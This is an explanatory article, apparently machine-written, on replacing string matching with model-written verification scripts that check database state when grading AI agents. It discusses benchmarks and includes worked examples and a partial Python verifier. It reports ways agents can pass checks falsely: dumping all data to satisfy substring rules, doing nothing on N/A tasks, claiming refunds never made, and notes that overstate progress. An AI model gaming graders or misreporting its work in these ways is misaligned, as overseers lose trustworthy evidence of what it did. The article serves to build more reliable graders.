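# Replacing string matching with model-written verification scripts in the grading of AI agents

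## What an agent leaves behind and what a grader decides

A verification script is a program that checks whether an AI agent has completed a particular task. A language model writes a separate script for each task. These scripts replace string matching, an older method that compares the agent's answer with a stored correct answer. A script can still read the answer, but it can also check what has changed in the database or files the agent was working on. For tasks such as booking a flight or cancelling an order, that change is most of what the user wanted.

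An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function with a name and arguments, for example `cancel_order(order_id)`. The model writes the call, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text before the model chooses its next step. The harness is the software that runs this loop and manages the model's prompts. The agent's environment consists of the tools and the files and databases they read and change.

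Many of these environments are built around a database of structured records, such as one entry per order with its date, status and price. For the retail part of the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) set up a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read or change this database only through 15 tools, seven of which can write to it. *Agent-World* (2026), a training system from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, similarly defines an environment as a pair (D, F), where D is the database and F is the set of tools. At each turn the agent either calls a tool from F, which may change D, or writes a message, which does not change D.

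When the agent stops, it leaves a trajectory, the recorded sequence of its messages and tool calls, and a final state, the contents of the environment at that moment. The last message usually contains the final answer, which can be inconsistent with the final state. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by telling the user it has booked a flight, when the outcome that matters is whether the database contains a reservation.

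### The verifier as a function

A verifier is anything that takes the evidence of an attempt and returns pass or fail. The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic uses the word "grader", as do Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the business of building training environments for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The clearest formal statement comes from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, a paper on generating verifiers automatically. They write T for the task statement, E₀ for the initial state of the environment, τ for the trajectory and E_f for the final state, which is what E₀ becomes once the tool calls in τ have run. A candidate is an attempt that the verifier has to judge. The verifier V is then a function:

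V(evidence) → PASS, FAIL or no verdict

The evidence for an agent task is drawn from E₀, τ and E_f. "No verdict" covers errors such as a script crash.

What the verifier receives differs by benchmark. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it receives the messages and the database before and after the attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in open-source Python projects, it receives the code with the agent's fix in place and runs tests inside it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it receives only the final files. These inputs limit what any script can check. A script cannot check what the agent said to the user if it receives only the final state, or what the agent did if it receives only the answer.

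A string comparison is a verifier that checks only the agent's answer. Anthropic classes string matching and checks on the final state together as code-based graders, separate from graders that rely on a model or a person. Replacing string matching with verification scripts therefore still leaves a code-based grader. The language model writes the script in advance and only code runs during grading, so the same evidence should produce the same verdict each time. An LLM judge, by contrast, is a language model that reads the attempt and gives the verdict itself.

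Writing the check in advance also makes it hard to write, because the attempts do not exist yet. The script's author, human or model, has the task statement, the initial state, and sometimes a reference solution, meaning one known correct way to do the task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty as an asymmetry: an agent needs one valid solution, while a verifier has to accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones.

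*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 127 tasks, each with an instruction, an initial state and a verification script, which an agent drafted and human experts refined. The scripts average about 210 lines of code. A run starts from the initial state, and the agent calls tools until it gives a response without a tool call. The script then inspects the environment, and the benchmark's software resets it for the next run. A verification script that a benchmark's makers release with it is the benchmark's official verifier.

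### Answers, changes, and tasks that want both

The evidence a grader needs depends on the task. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks for working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's management system. Information-seeking tasks, such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo", require a text answer. Content and configuration tasks, such as "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke", require a change to the site. Navigation tasks require the agent to bring up a particular page. WebArena compares text answers with a stored answer, and checks navigation and changes with programs that inspect the sites' pages and databases. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an audited re-release of the benchmark, labels the three types RETRIEVE, MUTATE and NAVIGATE, and requires the agent to state which one it performed.

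Plenty of requests want an answer and a change together. An example in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) asks the agent to sort a list of apartments by price and then give the name and price of the first. A retail task in τ-bench is more involved. The customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Yao and colleagues write the result as a product:

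r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent scores 0 if it gets the database right but leaves out a required amount, or if it gives both amounts correctly but leaves the database unchanged.

Tasks also differ in how much work lies between the request and the result. Some are a simple chain, such as creating an order, taking the order number that comes back, and looking up its details. *Agent-World* calls tasks "programmatic" when a chain cannot express them because they need conditions (such as calling a tool only if a record has a certain status), loops over many records, or aggregation of many results into a count or a total. One task in WebArena-Verified asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. An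 agent that works this out from the records has to go through the orders, drop those that did not succeed, group the rest by month and count them. The correct result is 12, 7, 5, 9, 5. An agent can complete a programmatic task through a series of tool calls, without writing a program.

### An invented example: the March orders

In an invented example, a shop's database holds five orders, and the owner tells an agent, "Cancel every unshipped March order over $100 and tell me the total refund."

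| Order | Date | Status | Amount | What a correct run does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 3 March | pending | $140.00 | cancels it and records a refund of $140.00 |
| 102 | 9 March | shipped | $220.00 | leaves it alone: already shipped |
| 103 | 17 March | pending | $85.00 | leaves it alone: not over $100 |
| 104 | 28 March | pending | $160.50 | cancels it and records a refund of $160.50 |
| 105 | 2 April | pending | $310.00 | leaves it alone: not a March order |

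A correct run ends with the agent reporting $300.50, the sum of the two refunds.

The task requires both a change and an answer, and it is programmatic on a small scale. The agent has to go through the orders, test each against three conditions, cancel those that meet all three and keep a running total. Orders 102, 103 and 105 each fail exactly one condition, so an agent that skips a condition will select one order too many. For example, if it skips the date check, it also cancels order 105 and reports $610.50.

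In Zhang and colleagues' notation, E₀ is the database in the table. The trajectory τ might contain a call that lists the orders, two cancellations, two refunds and a closing message. E_f is the database afterwards, with 101 and 104 cancelled, two new refund records, and the other three orders unchanged. A script for this task needs at least E_f and the closing message. To confirm that nothing else changed, it also needs E₀ or a stored copy of the relevant part.

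Suppose the reference solution cancels 101, then 104, and replies "$300.50". Another agent cancels 104 first and replies "Your refunds come to 300.50 dollars in total." That run is a valid variant, a correct candidate that differs from the reference solution. A third agent cancels both orders and reports the right total but records a refund only for 101. Its run is a near-miss, a wrong candidate that is almost correct. An agent that stops without doing anything produces a no-op. A sound script passes the reference solution and the valid variant and fails the near-miss and the no-op.

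### Two errors and two rates

A verifier can give a false pass to wrong or incomplete work, such as the run with the missing refund, or a false failure to correct work, such as the run that cancelled 104 first. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors false positives and false negatives. Both damage what *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls "outcome validity", which holds when a result is positive if and only if the agent actually succeeded at the task.

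Running a script on candidates whose correctness is already known shows how often it makes each error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a script for the March orders judges 10 correct candidates and 20 wrong ones.

| | Script passes | Script fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 7 | 3 (false failures) | 10 |
| Wrong candidates | 1 (false pass) | 19 | 20 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier passes, here 7/10, or 70%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong candidates that it fails, here 19/20, or 95%. The three false failures lower the TPR, and the one false pass lowers the TNR.

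A single accuracy figure would hide the difference. This script gives the right verdict on 26 of 30 candidates, or 87%, even though it rejects three in ten correct runs. A script that rejected every candidate would still be right on 20 of the 30. On VerifierBench, whose 222 tasks come with 1,566 correct candidates and 3,427 wrong ones, a useless verifier that always returned FAIL would be right about 69% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore report the two rates separately and summarise them as TPR + TNR − 100, in percentage points. That figure is 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict and 100 for a perfect one, and the invented script would get 65. They compute each rate task by task and then average, so that a task with many candidates weighs no more than a task with few. A crash or a timeout counts as a wrong verdict.

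Calculating either rate requires knowing which candidates are correct. A person can check five orders by hand. Yin and colleagues label each candidate when they construct it, based on the task's requirements and how they changed the solution, and then compare those labels with the official verifier's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues use the official verdict as the label, after discarding tasks and candidates that fail a set of checks. In both cases, a TPR of 70% measures agreement with labels, some of which may be wrong.

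A benchmark combines the verdicts into a score, usually the share of tasks an agent passes. In training, the verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what passed, or they are used to select the trajectories a model learns to imitate. Both *Agent-World* and the self-challenging agents of Zhou and colleagues use model-written scripts to produce verdicts for training.

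## Why string matching misgrades multi-step and database-changing tasks

String matching compares the agent's final reply with an answer that the task's author has stored. WebArena has three modes for the comparison. Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, reuse them for 532 longer and more tedious tasks on WebArena's sites, and define them as follows:

- `exact_match` passes a reply only if it is identical to the stored answer.
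- `must_include`, or substring matching, passes a reply if the stored answer occurs anywhere in it.
- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model whether the reply means the same as the stored answer. Miyai and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The fuzzy mode is a narrow kind of LLM judge, because the model decides only whether two texts agree and does not check whether the agent carried out the task.

### The three modes on the March orders

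In the invented shop example, a correct run cancels and refunds orders 101 and 104 and reports $300.50. WebArena has separate checks for tasks that change a site, but suppose a grader has only the string modes. The stored answer is "$300.50", or "300.50" for substring matching.

| Final reply | What the agent did | Right verdict | Exact | Substring | Fuzzy (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$300.5" | cancelled and refunded 101 and 104 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
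| "I refunded $140.00 for order 101 and $160.50 for order 104, so $300.50 in total." | cancelled and refunded 101 and 104 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| "The orders come to $140.00, $220.00, $85.00, $160.50 and $310.00." | nothing | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| A list of the totals for every possible selection of orders | nothing | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| "$300.50" | nothing | fail | pass | pass | pass |
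| "$300.50" | cancelled 101 and 104, and also 105 | fail | pass | pass | pass |

The last column gives the verdict a competent model should reach, since no fixed rule determines what a model will return.

Exact matching rejects both correct runs. Substring matching accepts the itemised reply despite its extra words, but rejects "$300.5" because the final zero is missing. The list of five order amounts fails because the correct answer is a sum that is not stored anywhere in the database. If the owner had asked only for the amount of order 104, the same list would have passed. An agent can also pass the original task without working out which orders to add, by listing the totals of all 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible selections of the five orders, one of which is $300.50.

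In the last two rows, the reply is exactly what a correct run would produce, so all three modes pass it. But one agent cancelled nothing, and the other cancelled an April order that the owner wanted to keep.

### Correct work that string rules reject

A correct reply can differ from the stored answer only in form, for example by writing the amount or date differently or putting the answer in a sentence. The checklist for benchmark designers by Zhu and colleagues therefore includes a check that string comparison allows for equivalent expressions and redundant words. A designer can store "$300.5" as a second acceptable answer, but only if they anticipate that format.

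Other tasks have several reasonable answers that differ in substance. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a benchmark in which agents translate questions into database queries. The question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. One reasonable query returns every country that ties for the smallest population, and another returns only one of them. BIRD compares the result of the agent's query with that of a stored query, so if countries tie, one of the two will fail. This can happen at more points in a longer task, because how the agent handles a tie, rounds a number or interprets a condition at any step can change the final answer.

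The stored answer may also fit the request poorly. Miyai and colleagues describe a WebArena task that tells the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The stored answer is a sentence explaining that the site cannot sort by rating and that the category has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was therefore marked as failing. Citing earlier work, they say that about 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. They argue that these faults did little harm while agents were weak and rarely succeeded, but have become more serious as agents improve.

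In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) used human reviewers to estimate how often WebArena's evaluator rejects correct work. They ran OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller selection from WebArena, in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written hints about procedure. In all four, the agent also kept a structured memory of its progress. Reviewers then checked every run that the automatic evaluator had failed, and changed a fail to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They gave the most weight to the state of the site, followed by screenshots, execution results and the final answer. The agent's own notes came last and could not override what the site showed.

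| Setting | Passed by the evaluator | Successes after review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no hints | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 9 (5.45 points) |
| 15 actions, hints | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 12 (7.27 points) |
| 25 actions, no hints | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 14 (8.49 points) |
| 25 actions, hints | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 12 (7.27 points) |

The reviewers found 47 successes among 468 failed runs, or about one in ten. These recovered runs make up between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes in each setting. If all 192 of the evaluator's passes were right, its true positive rate over the four settings was 192/239, or about 80%. The errors also affected some settings more than others. With a limit of 15 actions, the evaluator gave the agent the same score with and without hints, but after review the agent had completed three more tasks with hints than without. That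 difference is too small to be statistically significant.

String rules were one of several causes. Some agents gave a correct answer but used a format that the evaluator rejected, added harmless text, or listed items in a different order when the task did not specify one. Others changed the site correctly in a way that the final check missed, or reached a valid result and then ended the run with an action that the benchmark did not accept. In one run, the agent worked out the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport, about three hours and 24 minutes, but then produced a series of invalid final actions, and the benchmark recorded an execution error. The 47 recovered successes are therefore an upper limit on the number that string matching misgraded.

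Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so they could not have found a false pass, and their corrections could only raise the scores. They also ran each task only once per setting and relied on human judgment for the labels, with a second review for ambiguous cases. The direction of the error is less doubtful, because earlier work they cite also found that rule-based evaluators underreported the success of web agents, and ServiceNow found false failures when it audited all 812 WebArena tasks. ServiceNow repaired evaluators that did not fit their tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching. On the one baseline agent it tested, the revised benchmark produced about 11% fewer false failures, but that figure, too, reflects the whole revision and not just the change to string matching.

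### Wrong work that string rules accept

Substring matching checks only whether a reply contains the required text and ignores the rest. A check for "300.50" would pass both "I could not refund the $300.50" and the wrong amount "$1300.50". If the required text is very short, a reply may contain it by accident. Zhu and colleagues mention τ-bench tasks whose required text is as trivial as "4".

An agent can also exploit the substring rule by including everything in its answer. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent on τ-bench that outputs all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. An agent that does nothing passes 38% and 6%, because the correct outcome of those tasks is an unchanged database. Listing everything added the other 2 and 3.6 percentage points, on tasks where the required text came word for word from the database. WebArena has the same weakness,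 because its substring rule also ignores irrelevant text around the answer.

A language model can ignore differences of form, but it makes its own mistakes. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8. The model passed this reply, although it gave no total and its two figures add up to 53 minutes. WebArena also labels some tasks "N/A" because the agent cannot complete them. Zhu and colleagues found that the model accepts an empty reply to these tasks, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

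Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate agents' scores on WebArena by 1.4% to 5.2%. Their main text criticises WebArena for using the language model without validating it, but their item-by-item assessment credits WebArena with measuring the model's accuracy. Their estimate of the inflation cannot be combined with the successes that Gan and colleagues recovered to get a net error, because the two groups tested different agents on different selections of tasks. Together, the two studies show that WebArena's evaluators pass some failed attempts and fail some successful ones, so a score that looks about right may contain errors that cancel out.

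Comparing the reply with the stored answer more accurately would remove many of these false passes. On tasks that change something, though, even a perfect comparison can give the wrong verdict. "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke" has no informative answer to store, and an agent might reply "Done" whether or not it deleted the reviews. Where a task does have an informative answer, as the March orders task does, an agent can work out the figure from the records and report a refund it never made.

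Gan and colleagues found that agents' accounts of their own progress are often too favourable. In the setting with the highest score, 102 runs still counted as failures after review. The agent had recorded the task as at least 80% complete in 18 of them and fully complete in seven. In one run the agent entered the dates for a February sales report and noted substantial progress, but stopped before running the report. These were working notes, not replies to a user, but a grader that relies on the reply also relies on the agent's own account of its work.

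Comparing web addresses instead of replies has a similar weakness. ServiceNow describes a run in which the task requires the agent to retrieve data, but the agent misunderstands and only opens the right page. The original WebArena evaluator passes this run because it checks only that the agent reached the page.

Side effects are even harder to detect from the reply, because the agent may have no reason to mention them. In the last row of the table above, the agent also cancelled order 105 but still reported $300.50. The same can happen on tasks that ask only for information. If the owner asks how many March orders are pending, and the agent cancels one after counting them, its answer of "three" is still correct.

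### What careful matching can fix

Much of this criticism applies to crude string matching, and better versions are available. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) presents a benchmark of 231 goals on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each site has six designs from different periods of the web. Fixed rules grade 229 of the goals. Of these, 156 need only string rules, 39 a number comparison, 26 a list comparison, and eight a combination of two. An LLM judge grades the other two goals, which call for a subjective judgment.

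The rules do not work on the raw reply. The software first normalises the text, which means removing differences that do not affect the meaning:

- It standardises accents, quotation marks and dashes, ignores capitals and extra spaces, and strips formatting marks and punctuation from the ends.
- It looks for the stored text only between word boundaries, so "10" does not match inside "100".
- It converts numbers to a common form, whether the agent writes "57.7 million", "13th" or "thirteen". The numbers must then be equal, unless the task allows a stated tolerance.
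- It compares lists with or without regard to order, depending on the task.

A rule can also list several acceptable answers, or text that must not appear. For yes-or-no questions, it can check only the first sentence so that later explanation doesn't affect the result. For the March orders, a number comparison would treat "$300.5" and "$300.50" as equal.

Ishmam and Marino also tested the rules before using them. For each goal, a language model drafted the rule along with three correct answers and three plausible wrong ones. A second model then looked for answers that the rule would misjudge, and Ishmam and Marino reviewed the cases it flagged. Finally, software confirmed that each rule accepted the stored answer and the three correct ones, and rejected the three wrong ones and the stored answers of other tasks. In the process, they found and corrected five wrong stored answers.

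The rules agreed with an LLM judge on 99.87% of the runs that Ishmam and Marino had collected as training examples from a strong "teacher" agent. This is good evidence that the rules seldom reject correct answers, at least in that agent's style, but weak evidence that they catch wrong ones. The teacher worked from plans that people had refined, and the judge accepted 757 of its 768 runs, so a rule that passed every reply would have agreed with the judge at least 98.6% of the time.

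Another remedy is to fix the form of the answer in advance. Miyai and colleagues add instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words" to tasks that they grade by exact match. ServiceNow goes further and requires a reply in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. In its task on monthly order counts, each entry has one field for the month and another for the count. Each field has a set type, so the software treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month, and it handles dates, currencies and web addresses in a similar way. A status field replaces the catch-all "N/A", so an agent that cannot complete a task has to give a reason, such as a missing record or a lack of permission.

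A fixed format also makes it harder to pass by listing everything. If the reply to the March orders task has one field for one number, an agent cannot put 31 totals in it. However, the task then also tests whether the agent can follow the format. Zhu and colleagues accept this and count a reply that ignores a stated format as a genuine failure. ServiceNow argues that current models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. Invalid formats were still the main cause of nine of the 102 failed runs in Gan and colleagues' highest-scoring setting, though the errors were in browser actions rather than answers.

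This kind of matching has advantages for tasks that ask only for information. It costs almost nothing to run, because no model takes part in the grading. The same reply always gets the same verdict, so other researchers can repeat the grading or apply a corrected rule to old replies. Ishmam and Marino point out that these properties also suit reinforcement learning, where training may need a very large number of verdicts. When the answer is a short fact or a number that the task's author can store in advance, a longer program that inspects the database would add work and room for mistakes, with little benefit.

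### Where matching runs out

Normalisation, tolerances and fixed formats cannot help when the final reply lacks the evidence needed to grade the task. A string-based verifier checks only that reply, so two runs that end with the same reply get the same verdict, even if they leave the database in different states. Suppose one agent correctly cancels orders 101 and 104, another cancels nothing, and both reply "$300.50". The verifier must pass both or fail both, so one of its verdicts will be wrong.

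Better string matching can handle most variation in form and replies that list everything. It can also handle several correct answers if the task author can list them all or state a rule that covers them. It cannot detect a reply that falsely claims an action was taken or a side effect that the reply doesn't mention, and it has nothing to match when a request has no informative answer. The 229 of 231 goals in *TIMEWARP* are consistent with these limits, because Ishmam and Marino wrote goals whose outcomes are generally answer strings.

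They did find a way to check some actions with string matching. When an agent buys something in their shop, the site displays a confirmation code, which it calculates from the product and the chosen option. The agent has to send this code to the user. Because placing the order is the normal way to obtain the code, a simple comparison can confirm that the agent bought the right item.

The method requires control over the site and covers only actions that produce a code. It also cannot rule out extra actions, since an agent that bought the wrong item before the right one could still send the correct code. For the March orders, the shop could issue a code for each cancellation and refund, but the codes for 101 and 104 would not show whether the agent had left the other three orders alone.

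## How a script checks the final state of a database

To find out whether an agent left orders 102, 103 and 105 alone, a script has to compare the database after the run with the database before it. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the initial state, so that every run of the task starts from the same records.
2. Take a snapshot, which is a copy of those records.
3. Run the agent until it stops.
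4. Take a second snapshot.
5. Compute the difference between the snapshots: the rows that the run added, removed or changed.
6. Test the difference, the second snapshot or both against the task's requirements.

Fixing the initial state takes preparation. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao et al., 2026) presents PTC-Bench, a benchmark of 240 tasks on simulated calendars, delivery services, payment apps and similar software. Each task's file stores the complete initial state, and the simulated services are deterministic, so the same calls from the same start always return the same results. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes simulated personal computers that language models build, with websites, messaging services and files. A program writes each initial state under rules that remove chance. For example, dates are fixed text, not read from the clock, and a new record's id is the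 highest existing id plus one. Wang and colleagues keep a state only if two runs of the program produce the same result.

When the starting state and the tools are both deterministic, the final state can be rebuilt from the agent's recorded calls. *AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) points out that this allows a run to be replayed and scored again. A developer who corrects a faulty script can therefore regrade old runs without rerunning the model.

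For a correct run on the March orders, the difference between the snapshots is small:

| Table | Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 101 | pending | cancelled |
| Orders | 104 | pending | cancelled |
| Refunds | new | no row | order 101, $140.00 |
| Refunds | new | no row | order 104, $160.50 |

The script matches rows across the two snapshots by their primary key, the field that identifies each row in a table. For the orders, this is the order number. A person could find the changes in five orders by eye, but the computers that Wang and colleagues simulate contain about 171,600 database records on average by their last simulated day.

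### Comparing the whole final state

τ-bench compares complete databases. Each task stores the write calls that a correct run makes, such as the single return in the task with the water bottle. These calls turn the initial database into a target database, which the agent's final database has to match exactly. The agent is free to look up other records and to word its messages to the customer as it likes.

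This design is still in use. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adopts it as its only measure of success, partly because researchers usually report τ-bench results that way. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) applies exact matching of the final database to 1,000 tasks in ten domains. The design's great advantage is that nobody has to predict what an agent might do wrong. If the agent also cancels order 105, or makes any other stray change, its database differs from the target and it fails.

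The disadvantage is that this design accepts only one final state. Suppose the shop numbers refunds in the order it issues them. The reference solution starts with order 101, so that order gets refund 1 and order 104 gets refund 2. An agent that starts with order 104 reverses the numbers and fails, although the customers get the same money. If each refund also records the time, even an exact repeat of the reference solution will fail. In other tasks, the owner may not mind whether a refund goes to the customer's card or to store credit, but an agent that chooses differently from the reference solution will still fail.

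A developer can freeze the clock and leave generated ids out of the comparison. Choices that a task leaves open are harder to handle. If the instruction for the simulated customer does not name a payment method, for example, the customer might choose a different one in each run. Yao and colleagues removed such choices from their tasks. They wrote an instruction, ran an agent, read the trajectory and tightened the wording until they were certain it was unambiguous. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. They describe this as accepting slow annotation in return for fast grading. Removing open choices also restricts the benchmark to requests with one right outcome, which many real requests do not have.

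An agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the expected final state. τ-bench's policy, for example, requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it issues a return, but an agent that never asks can leave the same database as one that does. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for success.

### Testing particular records

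A script can instead test conditions on the records that matter to the task. AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 750 tasks on simplified versions of everyday apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), people wrote several assertions (conditions that must be true) for each task, and the final database has to satisfy all of them. Programmers use assertions in the same way in unit tests for their code.

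Jeong and Yoon build such conditions from three basic forms. For the March orders, they would look like this:

- A record exists: there is a refund for order 101.
- A field has a certain value: the status of order 101 is "cancelled".
- A field does not have a certain value: the status of order 105 is not "cancelled".

The 43,300 training tasks have two to ten conditions each, with an average of 5.4. There are also rules for the simulated company as a whole. For example, an event in one service may require a matching record in another. The software does not create that record automatically, so the grader can check after the run whether the agent created it.

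Suppose a script for the March orders checks four conditions: order 101 is cancelled, order 104 is cancelled, a refund of $140.00 exists for 101, and a refund of $160.50 exists for 104. The table contrasts this script with a whole-state comparison, assuming that the clock is frozen and refunds are numbered in the order they are issued.

| What the agent did | Right verdict | Whole-state comparison | Four conditions |
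|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled and refunded 101, then 104 | pass | pass | pass |
| Cancelled and refunded 104, then 101 | pass | fail | pass |
| Cancelled both but refunded only 104 | fail | fail | fail |
| Did everything correctly but refunded 101 twice | fail | fail | pass |
| Did everything correctly but also cancelled 105 | fail | fail | pass |

The four conditions don't check the refund numbers, so they accept the work in whichever sequence the agent does it. They also don't check order 105. The author can add a condition that order 105 is still pending, but only after realizing that an agent might change its status by mistake. ToolSandbox, another benchmark that *When Interfaces Speak* describes, lists forbidden events alongside the milestones an agent has to reach. Such a list has the same limit, because it covers only events that somebody thought to forbid.

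Record-level conditions suit tasks where the user cares about one result and many final states are acceptable. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses them for telephone support, where the agent has to guide a simulated customer, who can operate a simulated phone, until a fault is fixed. One condition, `assert_service_status("connected")`, checks whether the customer's service is active, regardless of which menus they opened or which settings they tried along the way.

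### Safeguards for record-level conditions

If an old record already meets a condition such as "a refund of $140.00 exists for order 101", the check passes even when the agent does nothing. Wang and colleagues met this problem when they generated tasks that involve saving an item to a list. If the list already existed, an old row could satisfy the check. Their scripts therefore share a set of functions that compare the final state with the initial one. One of these, `web_new_rows`, collects the primary keys of all rows that were in a table before the run. It then selects the rows in the final state that meet the condition and discards any whose key was in the table before the run.

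In one task, the agent has to identify a particular Bluetooth speaker from product photos and add it to a shopping cart. The check passes only if the cart contains a new row for that speaker. One run failed because the new row was for a different speaker, which had seemed plausible from the written listing.

`web_new_rows` finds only added rows. A cancelled order keeps its number, so the function would not return it. For the March orders, a script also has to compare each order's status before and after the run.

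The speaker check finds records by stable keys, which are names that don't depend on the order in which the software created the records. It finds the speaker by its slug, a short text label that identifies the product, and the recipient's message thread by the participant's name. A stable key must also be unique, and a participant's name may not be, because one person can take part in several threads. The system that Wang and colleagues built recorded this problem while generating tasks and noted that scripts should find threads by topic instead. In the shop, the script should find each refund by its order number, which exists before the run, and ignore the refund's own number.

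Running the script on the untouched initial state is a cheap test of the script itself. If nothing has happened yet, it should fail. With W₀ for the initial state and ∅ for the absence of any action or answer, Wang and colleagues write this requirement as:

V(W₀, W₀, ∅) = 0

This test led to an average of one revision per 20 tasks they kept. Zhang and colleagues similarly regenerate a script once if it accepts a candidate known to be wrong, such as the initial state. For their telephone tasks, Barres and colleagues use software that breaks the phone in several ways, applies the known repairs, and confirms that the task does not count as solved until every repair is in place. This can expose a script that accepts half-finished work, which testing only the initial state cannot do.

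The initial-state test applies to the script as a whole. A script with five conditions fails on the initial state even if only one condition fails, so the other four could be useless. The test also does not suit tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database, such as refusing a refund that the rules forbid, unless the script also requires an answer.

An agent can pass all these checks and still make changes the task didn't call for. The cart check above, taken alone, would pass an agent that put both speakers in the cart. To catch this, a script can take the full difference between the snapshots, subtract the required changes, and fail the run if anything is left. If an agent also cancels order 105, the cancellation is left over and the run fails. This gives much of the protection of a whole-state comparison without specifying the refund numbers in advance. The script's author must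 also list harmless changes to ignore, such as log entries and login times, or the script will reject every run that produces them.

### Joining the answer to the state

Where a task needs both an answer and changes, τ-bench multiplies the results of its two checks. Wang and colleagues do the same with any number of conditions. Each condition vᵢ takes the initial state W₀, the final state W and the agent's answer a, and returns 1 or 0:

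V(W₀, W, a) = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

A script can require both checks to succeed, or it can pass a run if either one does. Suppose one agent reports the correct amount, $300.50, but cancels nothing, while another makes the right changes but reports the wrong amount, $610.50. Accepting either check would pass both agents. Requiring both checks fails them, which is the right result when the checks cover two separate requirements. Accepting either check makes sense when both are ways of confirming the same requirement, for example if a site records a cancellation in an order's status or in a separate cancellations table.

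Whether a script requires all of its checks to pass or only one also affects its errors. If five checks must all pass, and each independently passes correct work 98% of the time, the script passes only 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of correct runs. If only one of two checks must pass, and each independently passes 5% of wrong runs, the script passes 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, of wrong runs. Real checks are rarely independent, but requiring more conditions tends to increase false failures, while accepting more alternatives tends to increase false passes.

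If the score is the average of the conditions, an agent that meets four of five gets 0.8, even if the one it missed was the refund. Wang and colleagues use partial scores in training but keep them small. A run that meets four of five conditions gets a reward of 0.08, and a complete run gets 1.

Sometimes the database and the agent's messages are both evidence of whether the agent met a requirement, as when the agent writes that it has cancelled a booking. In that case, Zhang and colleagues grade the requirement by the state of the database.

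#### Recomputing the expected answer

A script can compare the agent's answer with a stored value, such as an expected total of "$300.50", or compute the expected value itself. Mao and colleagues use both methods. For tasks with a fixed answer, their scripts extract the named fields from the agent's reply, ignore any surrounding text, and compare each field with a stored value. For tasks whose answer depends on the records, the scripts recompute the answer from the initial state. For example, a task might be to find restaurants that meet criteria for cuisine, distance, number of reviews, opening status and waiting time. The script applies the same criteria to the stored records, then checks that the agent's reply has the right number of restaurants, the right restaurants, the right order and the right details for each. Distances and ratings can differ by a small stated tolerance.

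Recomputing the expected answer keeps it correct if a developer changes an order in the initial database, which would make a stored answer wrong. The script has to calculate the answer from the initial state, because a correct run on the March orders leaves no unshipped March orders over $100, and a calculation from the final state would give $0.

The following script for the March orders combines recomputation with the safeguards above. It assumes that the agent gives its total in a named field and that the snapshots leave out timestamps.

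```python
def verify(before, after, answer):
    # Recompute from the initial state which orders are due
    due = {n: o["amount"] for n, o in before["orders"].items()
           if o["status"] == "pending"
           and o["month"] == 3 and o["amount"] > 100}

    # Orders: cancel those that are due, leave the rest unchanged
    expected = {n: {**o, "status": "cancelled"} if n in due else o
                for n, o in before["orders"].items()}
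    orders_ok = after["orders"] == expected

    # Refunds: take only new rows, and find them by order number
    new = [r for k, r in after["refunds"].items()
           if k not in before["refunds"]]
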